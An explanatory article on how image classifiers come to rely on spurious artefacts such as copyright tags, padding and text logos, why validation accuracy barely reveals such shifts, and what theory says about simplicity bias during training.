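# Detecting changes in what a neural network relies on when validation accuracy barely moves

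## Right answers for the wrong reasons

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "horse" or "boat". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are made of simple arithmetic units connected in long chains, and their behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Two versions of a network can give the same label to nearly every test picture while relying on different parts of the picture. For example, one might use the horse itself and the other a photographer's mark in the corner. The usual measure of quality is accuracy, the share of right answers, which does not show this difference.

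Engineers train a classifier on labelled examples. The network processes a batch of pictures, a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, and nothing in it specifies how to solve the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a network learning to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives pictures and labels but no statement of what makes a bird a waterbird. The network can therefore use any feature that correlates with the label. Engineers often start with a network already trained on a large general collection, rather than with random weights, and continue training it on a smaller collection for the task. This is called fine-tuning.

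A network can memorise its training pictures, so its score on them means little. Engineers therefore set aside some labelled pictures before training, called the validation set. Validation accuracy is the share of these pictures that the network labels correctly. Engineers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A common rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and discard the rest. The rule's weakness is that the validation pictures normally come from the same source as the training pictures, so both sets share any peculiarities of that source.

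A concept is a feature that a human can name, such as a wheel or a watermark, and that a network represents internally or uses in its decisions. An artefact is a feature that data collection introduces, such as a source tag, a ruler beside a skin lesion, or the colour cast of one scanner. When an artefact appears more often with one label than with the others, the data contain a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but not in general.

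Some spurious correlations would appear even in a perfectly fair sample of photographs. Waterbirds, for example, do spend more time near water. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations "world-induced" and distinguishes them from "sampling-induced" ones, which would arise if, say, only the waterbird photographs carried a signature. Which correlations count as spurious also depends on the task. Someone who wanted to classify habitats would want the model to use the background and would treat the plumage as the spurious feature. A person therefore has to decide what the classifier is for, because no statistic computed from the data can determine that.

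A spurious correlation is a property of the data, which a network may or may not use. Reliance is how much a network's output changes when a feature changes and everything else stays fixed. If f(x) is the network's score for "horse" on picture x, and x′ is the same picture without its watermark, then the average of f(x) − f(x′) over many pictures measures reliance on the watermark. A network may carry information about the watermark in its internal units and still have zero reliance on it.

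A model that gives right answers by relying on a spurious correlation is called a Clever Hans predictor. The name comes from a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century and seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse was responding to small involuntary movements of its questioner, and that it failed when it could not see the questioner or the questioner did not know the answer.

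### The horse photographs of PASCAL VOC

The best-known case in machine vision also involves horses. For years, researchers ranked image classifiers using PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on this collection. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) tested the same two further.

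For one of the two, the researchers took a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection, and fine-tuned it on PASCAL photographs. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. This model describes small patches all over the picture, summarises how they differ from the patches typical of the training set, and passes the resulting list of numbers to a simple linear classifier for each kind of object.

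The benchmark scores a classifier by average precision, which is higher when the classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The Fisher-vector classifier scored 80.45% on "horse" and the network scored 81.60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The network did much better over all 20 classes, with 72.12% against 59.99%.

To see what those scores depended on, the researchers used a heatmap method that divides a model's output among the pixels of the image. The method credited most of the network's output to the horse and its rider, but most of the Fisher-vector classifier's output to the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag from an online archive of horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, in both the training and test sets, and nobody had reported it in almost a decade.

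A heatmap only suggests what a classifier relies on, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier returned "horse". These individual examples establish that the tag can decide the answer, but not how often it does. A count over the test set partly answers that question. The Fisher-vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference for the network.

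Still, four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, so the tag alone cannot explain a score of 80%. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found that the classifier also relied on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and in some pictures on the horse and rider. Its results on other classes are similarly mixed.

| Class | Fisher vectors (average precision) | Neural network (average precision) | Main support for the Fisher-vector score |
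|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | Copyright tag, hurdles |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water in the lower part of the picture |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | The aeroplane, plus open sky above it |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Wool texture, some grass |

The Fisher-vector classifier depended on a copyright notice for "horse", but the gap on that class was only one point, too small to prompt a search for a cause. The 24-point gap on "sheep" would have prompted one. The gap on "boat" was between these two, and the classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

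Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast. The Fisher-vector method divides the picture into regions and gives each its own block of numbers, so a linear classifier can put weight directly on whatever regularly appears in one corner. The network started with filters learned from ImageNet, which contains many horse-like shapes in classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel". Both reasons are plausible, but the two models were also trained on different photographs (the 2007 edition for one, the 2012 edition for the other), so the comparison cannot isolate a single cause.

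The problem also occurs in newer network designs. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues (2025) found that vision transformers, like older convolutional networks, relied on artefacts in medical images.

### A change in the model or a change in the data

The two PASCAL classifiers are different kinds of model, but the same contrast can arise within one network over time. Reliance on an artefact is called an artefact bias. A network has acquired the bias if an earlier checkpoint lacks it and a later one has it, and has overcome the bias if the reverse is true. Suppose a network's tenth checkpoint labels 81% of the validation pictures correctly from the shape of the animals, and its twentieth labels 82% correctly with the help of the tag. An engineer who follows the usual rule of keeping the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy will keep the twentieth.

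The fine-tuned PASCAL network may contain a real example. It accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled the empty strips around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Around aeroplanes these strips are mostly smooth and blue, and when the researchers clustered the heatmaps, they found that the network was using the strips as evidence for "aeroplane". They then tried other ways of making the pictures square. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score on aeroplane pictures, and random noise lowered it most. Plain sky-blue strips raised the score on pictures without an aeroplane.

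They attribute this artefact to fine-tuning, which would make it an acquired bias, but they leave open how much image padding during the earlier ImageNet training contributed. Settling this would require running the same padding test on the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

Changes of this sort are easy to confuse with dataset shift and concept drift, which are changes in the data and can happen while the weights stay fixed. In dataset shift, the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on, for instance because a hospital has bought a new scanner. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes over time, as when a pattern of card payments that used to be ordinary becomes a sign of fraud. ("Concept" in this term means the thing to be predicted, not a nameable feature such as a watermark.) When a network acquires or overcomes an artefact bias, its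 weights change, though the data may not.

A shift in the data often reveals an existing bias. If the horse archive stopped printing its tag, the Fisher-vector classifier would do worse on new photographs from that archive, even though the classifier had not changed and had relied on the tag since training. To attribute a difference to the model, one has to run every checkpoint on the same fixed set of inputs, called a probe set. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a network that learned to play the video game Breakout. They saved 200 checkpoints during training and ran them all on the same recorded frames, instead of letting each one play its own game.

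### Models trained without labels

Clever Hans predictors can arise even without labels. Many current systems add a small classifier to a foundation model, which has learned from a huge collection of data without labels for any particular task. The foundation model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and works well when it gives similar lists to pictures of the same kind of thing. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, examined several such models and found that they often gave similar lists to the right pictures for a bad reason. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported this problem in anomaly detectors, which learn what normal items look like and flag the rest. Every detector it studied had the problem in at least some cases.

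One of the models was PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. PubMedCLIP correctly gave similar representations to chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, but largely because of the text annotations printed on the films. According to BIFOLD, the researchers' own institute in Berlin, PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP, and fine-tuning on medical images did not remove it (*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*).

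The researchers attributed this more to the training method than to the data. Text in a picture helps greatly in finding its caption, so CLIP's training amplifies the text's influence. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by comparing differently cropped copies of the same picture, did not respond to text this way, but they had a different bias. In pictures of anglers with their catch, the similarity between pictures came from the person and hardly at all from the fish.

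An industrial anomaly detector in the same work depended partly on fine pixel noise. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that produced better images and smoothed the noise away, the detector missed many more defects. This dataset shift exposed a reliance the detector already had.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a 2024 preprint by Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, tested two networks on telling eight kinds of truck apart in 400 pictures. A classifier built on CLIP got 85.0% right, and a comparable network trained with labels in the ordinary way got 83.8%. But CLIP's representation of garbage trucks relied on a text logo in the lower left corner of some of the pictures. When Kauffmann and colleagues pasted a similar logo onto every test picture, the CLIP-based classifier dropped to 80.5%, below the ordinary network, which fell only to 83.2%. More than half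 of the CLIP-based classifier's errors were now other trucks misidentified as garbage trucks.

They then removed the few feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the pictures with the pasted logo rose from 80.5% back to 85.0%. This overcame the artefact bias, or very nearly did, by editing the network rather than training it further. Accuracy on the original test pictures went from 85.0% to 85.2%, a difference of one picture in 400.

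## Why accuracy hardly moves

Making CLIP less sensitive to text helped it on the truck pictures with a pasted logo but hardly changed its accuracy on the original ones. This is because accuracy is an average over all the test pictures, and a change in what a model relies on often alters its answers on only a small fraction of them.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Divide a validation set into groups that do not overlap. If w_g is the share of pictures in group g, and a_g is the accuracy within that group, then

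accuracy = Σ w_g × a_g

Suppose a network labels pictures "horse" or "no horse", and a watermark usually accompanies horses. The watermark agrees with the label in the majority group, which contains horse pictures with the watermark and other pictures without it. The minority group contains horse pictures without the watermark and other pictures with it. If p is the majority group's share of the pictures, and a_maj and a_min are the accuracies on the two groups, overall accuracy is p × a_maj + (1 − p) × a_min.

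Suppose there are 10,000 validation pictures, and the watermark agrees with the label in 95% of them (the majority group) but not in the rest (the minority group). Checkpoint A relies on the horse and is right on 94% of each group. Checkpoint B, saved later in the same training run, relies largely on the watermark and is right on 97% of the majority group and 40% of the minority group.

| Group | Pictures | A correct | B correct |
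|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,500 | 8,930 (94%) | 9,215 (97%) |
| Minority | 500 | 470 (94%) | 200 (40%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,400 (94.0%) | 9,415 (94.15%) |

B gets 270 fewer pictures right in the minority group and 285 more in the majority group, so it gets 15 more right overall. With these shares, one point of accuracy in the majority group counts as much as 19 points in the minority group. A rise of three points in the majority group can therefore offset a fall of up to 57 points in the minority group. If the two groups were the same size, A would still score 94%, but B would score 68.5%.

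The gap of 0.15 points is also not statistically significant. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n pictures is √(a(1 − a)/n), about 0.24 points here. Both checkpoints run on the same pictures, so the standard error of the difference depends on how many pictures only one of them gets right. That number is between 555 and 1,185, so the standard error of the difference is between 0.24 and 0.34 points.

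Small accuracy gaps between real training runs are also often noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base, a language model, on a single task. The best 15% of runs by validation accuracy beat the average run by only 0.09 points on the test set. For the larger BERT-large, most of the spread between runs reflected real differences in quality. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that comparisons of two single models in medical imaging should allow for the variation between runs of the same model, which raises the evidence needed to call one better.

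A larger validation set would reduce the noise but would not solve the main problem. With a million pictures from the same source, the standard error of each score would shrink to about 0.024 points. The engineer could then be confident that B is better on pictures from that source, and would have a stronger reason to keep it even though it relies on the watermark.

### How far two networks can disagree

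Two classifiers with similar scores may still give different answers on many pictures. They can disagree on a picture only if at least one of them is wrong, because each picture has only one correct answer. If their error rates are e1 and e2, they disagree on at most e1 + e2 of the pictures, and they reach this limit when they are never wrong on the same picture. For checkpoints A and B the limit is 6% + 5.85% = 11.85%, or 1,185 pictures, although their scores differ by only 15 pictures.

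*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves this bound and measures how much disagreement occurs in practice. The researchers trained networks several times with the same design and data, varying only random details such as the initial weights and the order of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the networks averaged 94.0% accuracy and any two of them disagreed on 5.7% of the test pictures. On ImageNet they averaged 76% and disagreed on 15.2%. Even when the researchers fixed every random choice they could, the finished networks disagreed on 3.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, because tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic made the weights diverge within 100 training steps.

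Disagreement between two networks is weak evidence of a change in what they rely on, because networks that use the same features can still label borderline pictures differently. In the CIFAR-10 runs, a second network disagreed with the first on only 2.6% of the pictures the first had labelled correctly, but on 54% of those it had labelled wrongly. Much of the disagreement was therefore over pictures that were hard to classify anyway.

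### Identical answers from different features

Agreement between two classifiers' labels is no better evidence that they rely on the same feature. Let o(x) be 1 if picture x contains a horse, and let c(x) be 1 if x carries the watermark, with both 0 otherwise. If c(x) = o(x) for every validation picture, then the minority group is empty, p = 1, and a classifier that returns o(x) gives the same labels as one that returns c(x). The two classifiers therefore have the same accuracy, and they match on any other statistic that depends only on the labels they return.

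Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use this argument to show why more testing may not help. Their example is a network that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays but relies on how the patient's body is positioned. If a tester adds data from another hospital where positioning doesn't predict disease, the network makes mistakes and the tester notices. But if positioning still predicts disease there, the tester learns no more from the new results than from the old ones.

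A single patient who is ill but positioned the way healthy patients usually are could show whether the model relies on the disease or the position. If no such patient occurs in the available data, someone has to produce the case deliberately. Oh and Jin describe two ways to do this, either editing the image to show the disease while keeping the position fixed, or finding a ward that images every patient in the same position. Both require knowledge from outside the model and its test record, about what the disease looks like or where position and illness are no longer correlated.

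Perfect agreement of this kind is an idealisation, but trained networks can come close enough for the problem to matter. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that two image classifiers, ResNet and SWAG, were both accurate on a task about glasses but relied on different features, including different spurious ones. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "decision-basis multiplicity" to describe models of similar accuracy that give the same answer to the same input but rely on different features. It measures this with attributions, scores that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For each input on which two models agree, it calculates the share of the k highest-scoring features that the models have in common.

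### Underspecification

This is a case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training source. The pipeline includes the network design, the training data, the training procedure and the validation test. Underspecification matters when the models behave differently on other data, because the pipeline provides no way to choose between them.

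A standard epidemic model shows how different parameter values can fit the same data equally well but predict different outcomes. The two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 23% with the first pair of values and about 40% with the second. Which values the fitting procedure returns depends on its arbitrary starting point.

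D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call a structural failure, in which the spurious feature carries information that the rest of the picture lacks. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and may base that judgement on more than the photograph shows. If so, a network needs the ink to reach the highest possible validation accuracy, and every well-trained network should acquire the same bias. In an underspecified pipeline, a network that ignores the spurious feature could score just as well, so networks from the same pipeline should differ by chance in how much they rely on it.

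To look for such differences, the researchers trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. They then compared the networks on ordinary test data and on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one property.

One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet, and 30 copies of a larger network called BiT. The BiT copies all started from the same checkpoint and differed only in their fine-tuning. The stress tests included damaged versions of the ImageNet test pictures and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

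| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The spread was much smaller for brightness changes and ObjectNet, so chance affected some properties of the networks far more than others. The BiT results are more relevant to fine-tuning, since those copies diverged after starting from identical pre-trained weights. These tests show that the networks process pictures differently,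 but they don't identify the features each one relies on.

An experiment with language models came closer to measuring reliance on a particular feature. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. Each sentence in the stress test mentioned one person by profession and another person, and its wording made clear which of them the pronoun referred to. They switched the pronoun between male and female and recorded how much the model's probability for the profession changed. The change should be zero for a model that ignores gender.

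The correlation between these changes and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.26 in one model to 0.51 in another. It was almost unrelated to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08, with a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.28). The correlation is an imperfect measure of reliance because it reflects how closely a model's changes follow the employment figures more than how large those changes are. Even so, models with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably in how they treated gender, and a model could be accurate without a strong link between gender and profession.

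The widest gap comes from earlier work on the same language model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the ordinary test stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tested pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but the two contain the same words, and in the training data, sentences that share many words often do follow from each other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A model at 0.0% accepted the swapped sentence every time. Swapped pairs belong to the minority group in the worked example, and the ordinary test evidently contained too few examples like them to affect overall accuracy.

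These comparisons show that networks with the same validation score can behave quite differently. Because all of them are between separate runs, they do not show when a network acquires or loses a bias within one run.

### A formal definition

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, turn underspecification into a quantity for tasks with two labels. Let H be the set of all models that a given network design can represent. Let H′ be the largest subset of H whose members meet these conditions, where risk means average loss and the thresholds ε_tr and ε_val are small:

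- the risk on the training data is below ε_tr;
- the risk on the validation data is below ε_val;
- any two different members give different labels with probability close to 1 on data from outside the training distribution.

The degree of underspecification is the ratio of volumes vol(H′)/vol(H). A larger ratio means that arbitrary details of training have more influence on which model comes out.

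Taken literally, the last condition is too strict. There are only two labels, so two models that both disagree with a third on nearly every input must mostly agree with each other. H′ could therefore contain at most two models, and its volume would be zero however ambiguous the data were. The definition makes more sense as a description of what to look for than as a number to calculate.

Teney and colleagues train several networks at once and count how many they can make different. For each network they compute the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes. They add a penalty to the loss equal to cos² of the angle between two networks' gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles, in which case small input changes that affect one network's output tend to leave the other's unchanged. A second penalty keeps the gradients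 close to how natural pictures vary. Without it, two networks could differ only in their response to pixel patterns that never occur in photographs, and would give the same answers on every real picture.

The researchers used this method to produce three networks that answered questions about photographs. The networks gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data, but heatmaps indicated that they used different objects in the picture. Because the researchers deliberately made the networks differ, the result shows that such solutions exist, but not how often ordinary training finds them.

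Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, validation data from the training source cannot identify the model that will perform best on data from elsewhere. They note that other researchers have suggested the opposite. The results of D'Amour and colleagues give each position some support. BiT copies with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have higher accuracy on ObjectNet (a rank correlation of 0.47), but for ResNet-50 the relationship was weaker and could have been due to chance.

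### An artefact worth 0.02 percent

A controlled experiment shows that a network can rely on an artefact that contributes little to its accuracy. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) used MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, normally white on black. They gave each training picture of one digit a 20% chance of being coloured and left all other pictures white, so a coloured picture always showed that digit.

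They tested the trained networks on a realistic set, with the same 20% of the chosen digit in colour, and on a set in which every digit was coloured. All the networks scored about 99% on the realistic set, only about 0.02 percent better than on pictures without colour.

A gain of that size is expected, given each group's share of the data. One digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so the coloured pictures are about 2% of the total. A network that recognises 99% of digits by their shape can use colour to correct only the mistakes it would have made among those 2%. That is 1% of 2%, or 0.02% of all pictures, about two in 10,000.

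When every picture was coloured, some networks lost little accuracy, while others fell as low as 10%, the score a network gets by giving the same answer for all ten digits. Anders and colleagues attribute the 10% score to networks that predicted from the colour alone. The realistic test had no coloured pictures of the other nine digits, which are the pictures that expose this reliance, so accuracy on them could not affect the average.

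How much a network relied on colour also depended on which digit was coloured. In a related experiment, the researchers trained ten networks, each with a different digit coloured. All ten scored 98% to 99% on uncoloured pictures. On fully coloured pictures, the networks for the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9 scored below 30%, while those for 2 and 4 had barely learned to use the colour or had not learned to use it at all. The share of coloured pictures was the same for every network, so it does not alone determine whether a network acquires the bias.

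Some of the lost accuracy may have another cause. The networks had never seen the other digits in colour, and unfamiliar pictures can cause errors even in a network that has learned no link between the colour and a label. For instance, the network for the digit 2 lost some accuracy on coloured pictures, but its mistakes were not concentrated on the answer "2". Reliance on the artefact should make a network wrongly give the label that goes with the artefact, so it helps to look at which wrong answers appear as well as how many.

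### When accuracy does reveal the change

Ordinary accuracy can reveal a change in reliance if the minority group is large enough. In the table, checkpoints A and B are the same as in the worked example, and only the make-up of the validation set varies.

| Minority group's share | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 97.0% | +3.0 |
| 1% | 94.0% | 96.4% | +2.4 |
| 5% | 94.0% | 94.15% | +0.15 |
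| 10% | 94.0% | 91.3% | −2.7 |
| 20% | 94.0% | 85.6% | −8.4 |
| 50% | 94.0% | 68.5% | −25.5 |

The scores are equal when the minority group makes up about 5.3% of the pictures. Above that share B scores lower, and at 10% the gap is large enough to prompt questions. Below it B scores higher, which looks like ordinary progress. The close match at 5% therefore depends on the numbers in the example, and an acquired bias can also raise the score by several points. Accuracy stays still more reliably in cases like the coloured digits, where a network already gets nearly everything right from the object and an artefact can add almost nothing, whatever the exact shares.

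Reporting accuracy separately for each group avoids the problem. In the example, this gives 94% against 40% in the minority group. That gap is far too large to be chance, even with only 500 pictures, though smaller groups give rougher estimates. This only works if someone first suspects the artefact and records which pictures contain it.

Validation data from another source can reveal an unsuspected bias, because the artefact a network relies on may be absent there or go with different labels. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021, discussed by Oh and Jin) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays came from different places, and the networks used signs of where each image was taken, including the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping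 random patches of the same size. The networks did well on held-out images from the original sources but lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

A network may score lower at a new hospital because it relied on an artefact or because the new images are harder. Comparing several networks on the same new images is more informative. D'Amour and colleagues did this with ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and that differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning. The networks' scores varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of these photographs could not easily explain the difference. Two of the networks also gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but not for the new one. All the networks were tested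 on the same unfamiliar photographs, so the extra variation must come from differences between the networks.

Testing on data from another source reveals reliance on an artefact only if the artefact no longer predicts the label there. In the COVID-19 work, the side markers stopped predicting the diagnosis at new hospitals. But patient positioning was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets, so a network could rely on it and still pass a test on either one.

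## How reliance on a feature grows and fades during training

Networks often learn a simple spurious feature in the first few passes through the training data, and learn the intended feature later or not at all. Researchers have studied this order by analyzing very small networks mathematically and by measuring larger ones at intervals during training.

### Why the simpler feature comes first

In the watermark example, the network gives each picture x a score f(x), which is positive for "horse" and negative for "no horse". The margin m is f(x) if the picture contains a horse and −f(x) if it doesn't, so a large positive margin means a confident right answer. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). A picture's influence on the next weight update is proportional to the size of this loss's slope, 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Pictures the network already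 gets right with confidence therefore have little further effect.

Suppose again that the watermark agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures. An untrained network has margins near zero, so every picture has an influence of 0.5. All the pictures push the network towards using the horse, for a net push of 0.5. The majority group pushes it towards using the watermark and the minority group pushes it away, for a net push of 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45. By this count the network should learn to use the horse slightly sooner. It learns to use the watermark first because the watermark is easier to learn. The watermark is always the same few pixels in the same place, so a small change to the weights has a large effect on the score, whereas horses vary in shape, colour and position. The tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complex ones is called simplicity bias.

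Suppose the network has learned only the watermark. The scores that minimise its loss are ±log(0.95/0.05), or about ±2.94. Each majority picture then has an influence of 0.05 and each minority picture 0.95, so both groups contribute 0.0475 when weighted by size. These contributions cancel for the watermark, so reliance on it stops growing, but they add up to 0.095 for the horse, which is 19% of the original 0.5. Half of that 0.095 comes from the minority pictures, which are 5% of the total. If the network can memorise those pictures one by one, the remaining pressure to learn the horse disappears too.

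Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derived the general formula in *Complexity Matters*. The spurious correlation reduces the push towards the harder feature to 4p(1 − p) times what it would otherwise be, where p is again the majority group's share.

| Majority group's share | Remaining push towards the harder feature |
|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 100% |
| 60% | 96% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
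| 99% | 4% |

Shrinking influence is probably not the only cause. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained with a squared loss on data that form clusters. The networks learned features of the larger clusters faster and still gave them more weight after training converged, even with a penalty on large margins. The difference in weight depends on the spread within clusters. In their formula, if every cluster centre is at distance 1 from the origin and the average variance is 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With no spread, both get a weight of 1.

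### Two phases of early training

In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) worked out when a spurious feature dominates a two-layer network. In their model, each example is the sum of a core feature v_c (which defines the class), a spurious feature v_s and random noise. Each feature has a noise-to-signal ratio R = σ/‖v‖, its spread divided by its magnitude. A low ratio makes a feature easy to learn.

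In the first phase, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The core feature's contribution grows at a rate proportional to ‖v_c‖² times the share of examples in its class. For the spurious feature, the rate is proportional to ‖v_s‖² times the difference between the share of examples that have the feature and belong to that class and the share that have it and belong to the other class. With two equal classes and 95% agreement, the multipliers of ‖v_c‖² and ‖v_s‖² are 0.5 and 0.45, so the spurious feature's contribution grows faster when ‖v_s‖² is more than about 11% larger than ‖v_c‖².

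The second phase begins when this nearly linear model has converged and the network starts to learn more complicated functions. For majority examples, where the correct output is 1 or −1, the core feature then contributes at most √2 × R_s/R_c, plus small error terms. If the spurious feature's ratio R_s is a tenth of the core feature's ratio R_c, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14. Yang and colleagues sometimes require only that R_s be smaller than R_c, but the bound is informative only if R_s is much smaller. When the two are equal, the bound is 1.41, which still allows the core feature to supply the whole output. The theorem also assumes that the minority groups' share of the data shrinks toward zero as the training set grows.

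Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits, with 99.5% of each class in a matching colour, and up to the second epoch (one pass through the training data) its output for this majority depended almost entirely on colour. They also found a bias that had not been introduced deliberately. A network trained on a nine-class subset of ImageNet associated green leaves with insects by the eighth epoch and still did at the end of training. Its accuracy was 96.0% on the test set but only 80.8% on frog pictures from the minority group.

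A small initial advantage can grow quickly. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a convolutional network in which the strength x of each learned feature follows x_(t+1) = x_t + ηA·x_t², where η is the step size and A depends on the data, so the network learns a feature faster as x grows. If β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features in the input, the network learns the spurious one first when β_c³ < β_s³(2p − 1). At p = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only 3.6% stronger than the core feature for this to happen. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first despite the imbalance.

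### Features with adjustable difficulty

Such theories are hard to test on photographs, because there is no exact measure of how much simpler a watermark is than a horse. Qiu and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which they could set the difficulty of each feature. Each example is a list of entries equal to +1 or −1. One block of entries, the core feature, determines the label. Another block determines the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a chosen share p of the examples. The remaining entries are random.

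They used two kinds of function for both features:

- **Parity** multiplies all the entries in the block. Every entry matters, and knowing all but one gives no information about the answer.
- **Staircase** takes the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. The first entry already gives a partial answer, and each further term improves it.

The time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, the number of entries in the block, while the time needed to learn a staircase grows only polynomially. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to real data, in which learning the easy parts of a task helps with the harder parts.

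They trained a two-layer network with 100 internal units, mostly on a constant supply of new examples so that it could not memorise them. They then tested it on data with majority and minority groups of equal size, using two measures for each feature. The first is the correlation between the feature and the network's answers, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. The second, called the decoded correlation, is how well a new final layer can predict the feature from the network's internal units after being fitted to do so.

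The spurious feature delayed learning of the core feature. The researchers counted the epochs until the correlation with the core feature reached 0.95, repeating each experiment 30 times. Simple spurious features caused long delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. The strength of the spurious correlation made little difference up to about p = 0.8. Beyond that, training time rose steeply, roughly as the 4p(1 − p) formula suggests. Even at p = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With a fixed set of 20,000 examples, however, many parity runs ended with a low core correlation, and the result depended heavily on the random starting weights.

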